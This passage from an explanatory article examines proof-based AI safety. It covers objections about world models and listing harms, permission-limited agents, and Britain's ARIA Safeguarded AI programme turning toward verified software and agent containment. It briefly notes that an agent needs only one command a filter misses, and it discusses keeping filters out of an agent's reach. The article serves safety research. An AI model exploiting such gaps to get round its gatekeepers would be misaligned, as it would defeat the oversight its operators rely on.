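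Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can become weak over many steps. Because people are especially hard to predict, they suggest a model that allows a range of human behaviour and a proof that covers all of it. As with the car's uncertain brakes, a wider range means the agent is allowed fewer actions.

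They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker only has to predict the consequences of one successful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might carry out. For example, a filter protecting a database has to recognise every command that would wipe it, even though an agent needs to know only one. Their most persuasive reply is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

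The other objection is that nobody can list all the harms. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as tasks become more open-ended. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with the advice. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and they expect AI to help write and criticise specifications.

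A designer can partly avoid the problem by listing permitted actions instead of harms. For example, the designer could let the file agent edit only a copy of one file, which a person then reviews. This prevents many harms that nobody thought of, but it makes the agent less useful, and the reviewer may still approve a harmful edit.

Research on the missing models continues. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models as a research direction but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors a program can measure and whose consequences it can prove. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a model safe to rely on, because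 errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has since narrowed its aims. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at first. It aimed to show that AI could be useful in areas such as energy grids while meeting mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for proofs, and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that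 events had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because anyone can run an openly available model without a gatekeeper.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation, so the change of course does not show that the critics were right about world models. But it moves the work to a field where their objection is weakest, because people wrote the rules that software follows. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim of the projects is to contain AI agents, which could help keep a filter out of an agent's reach.
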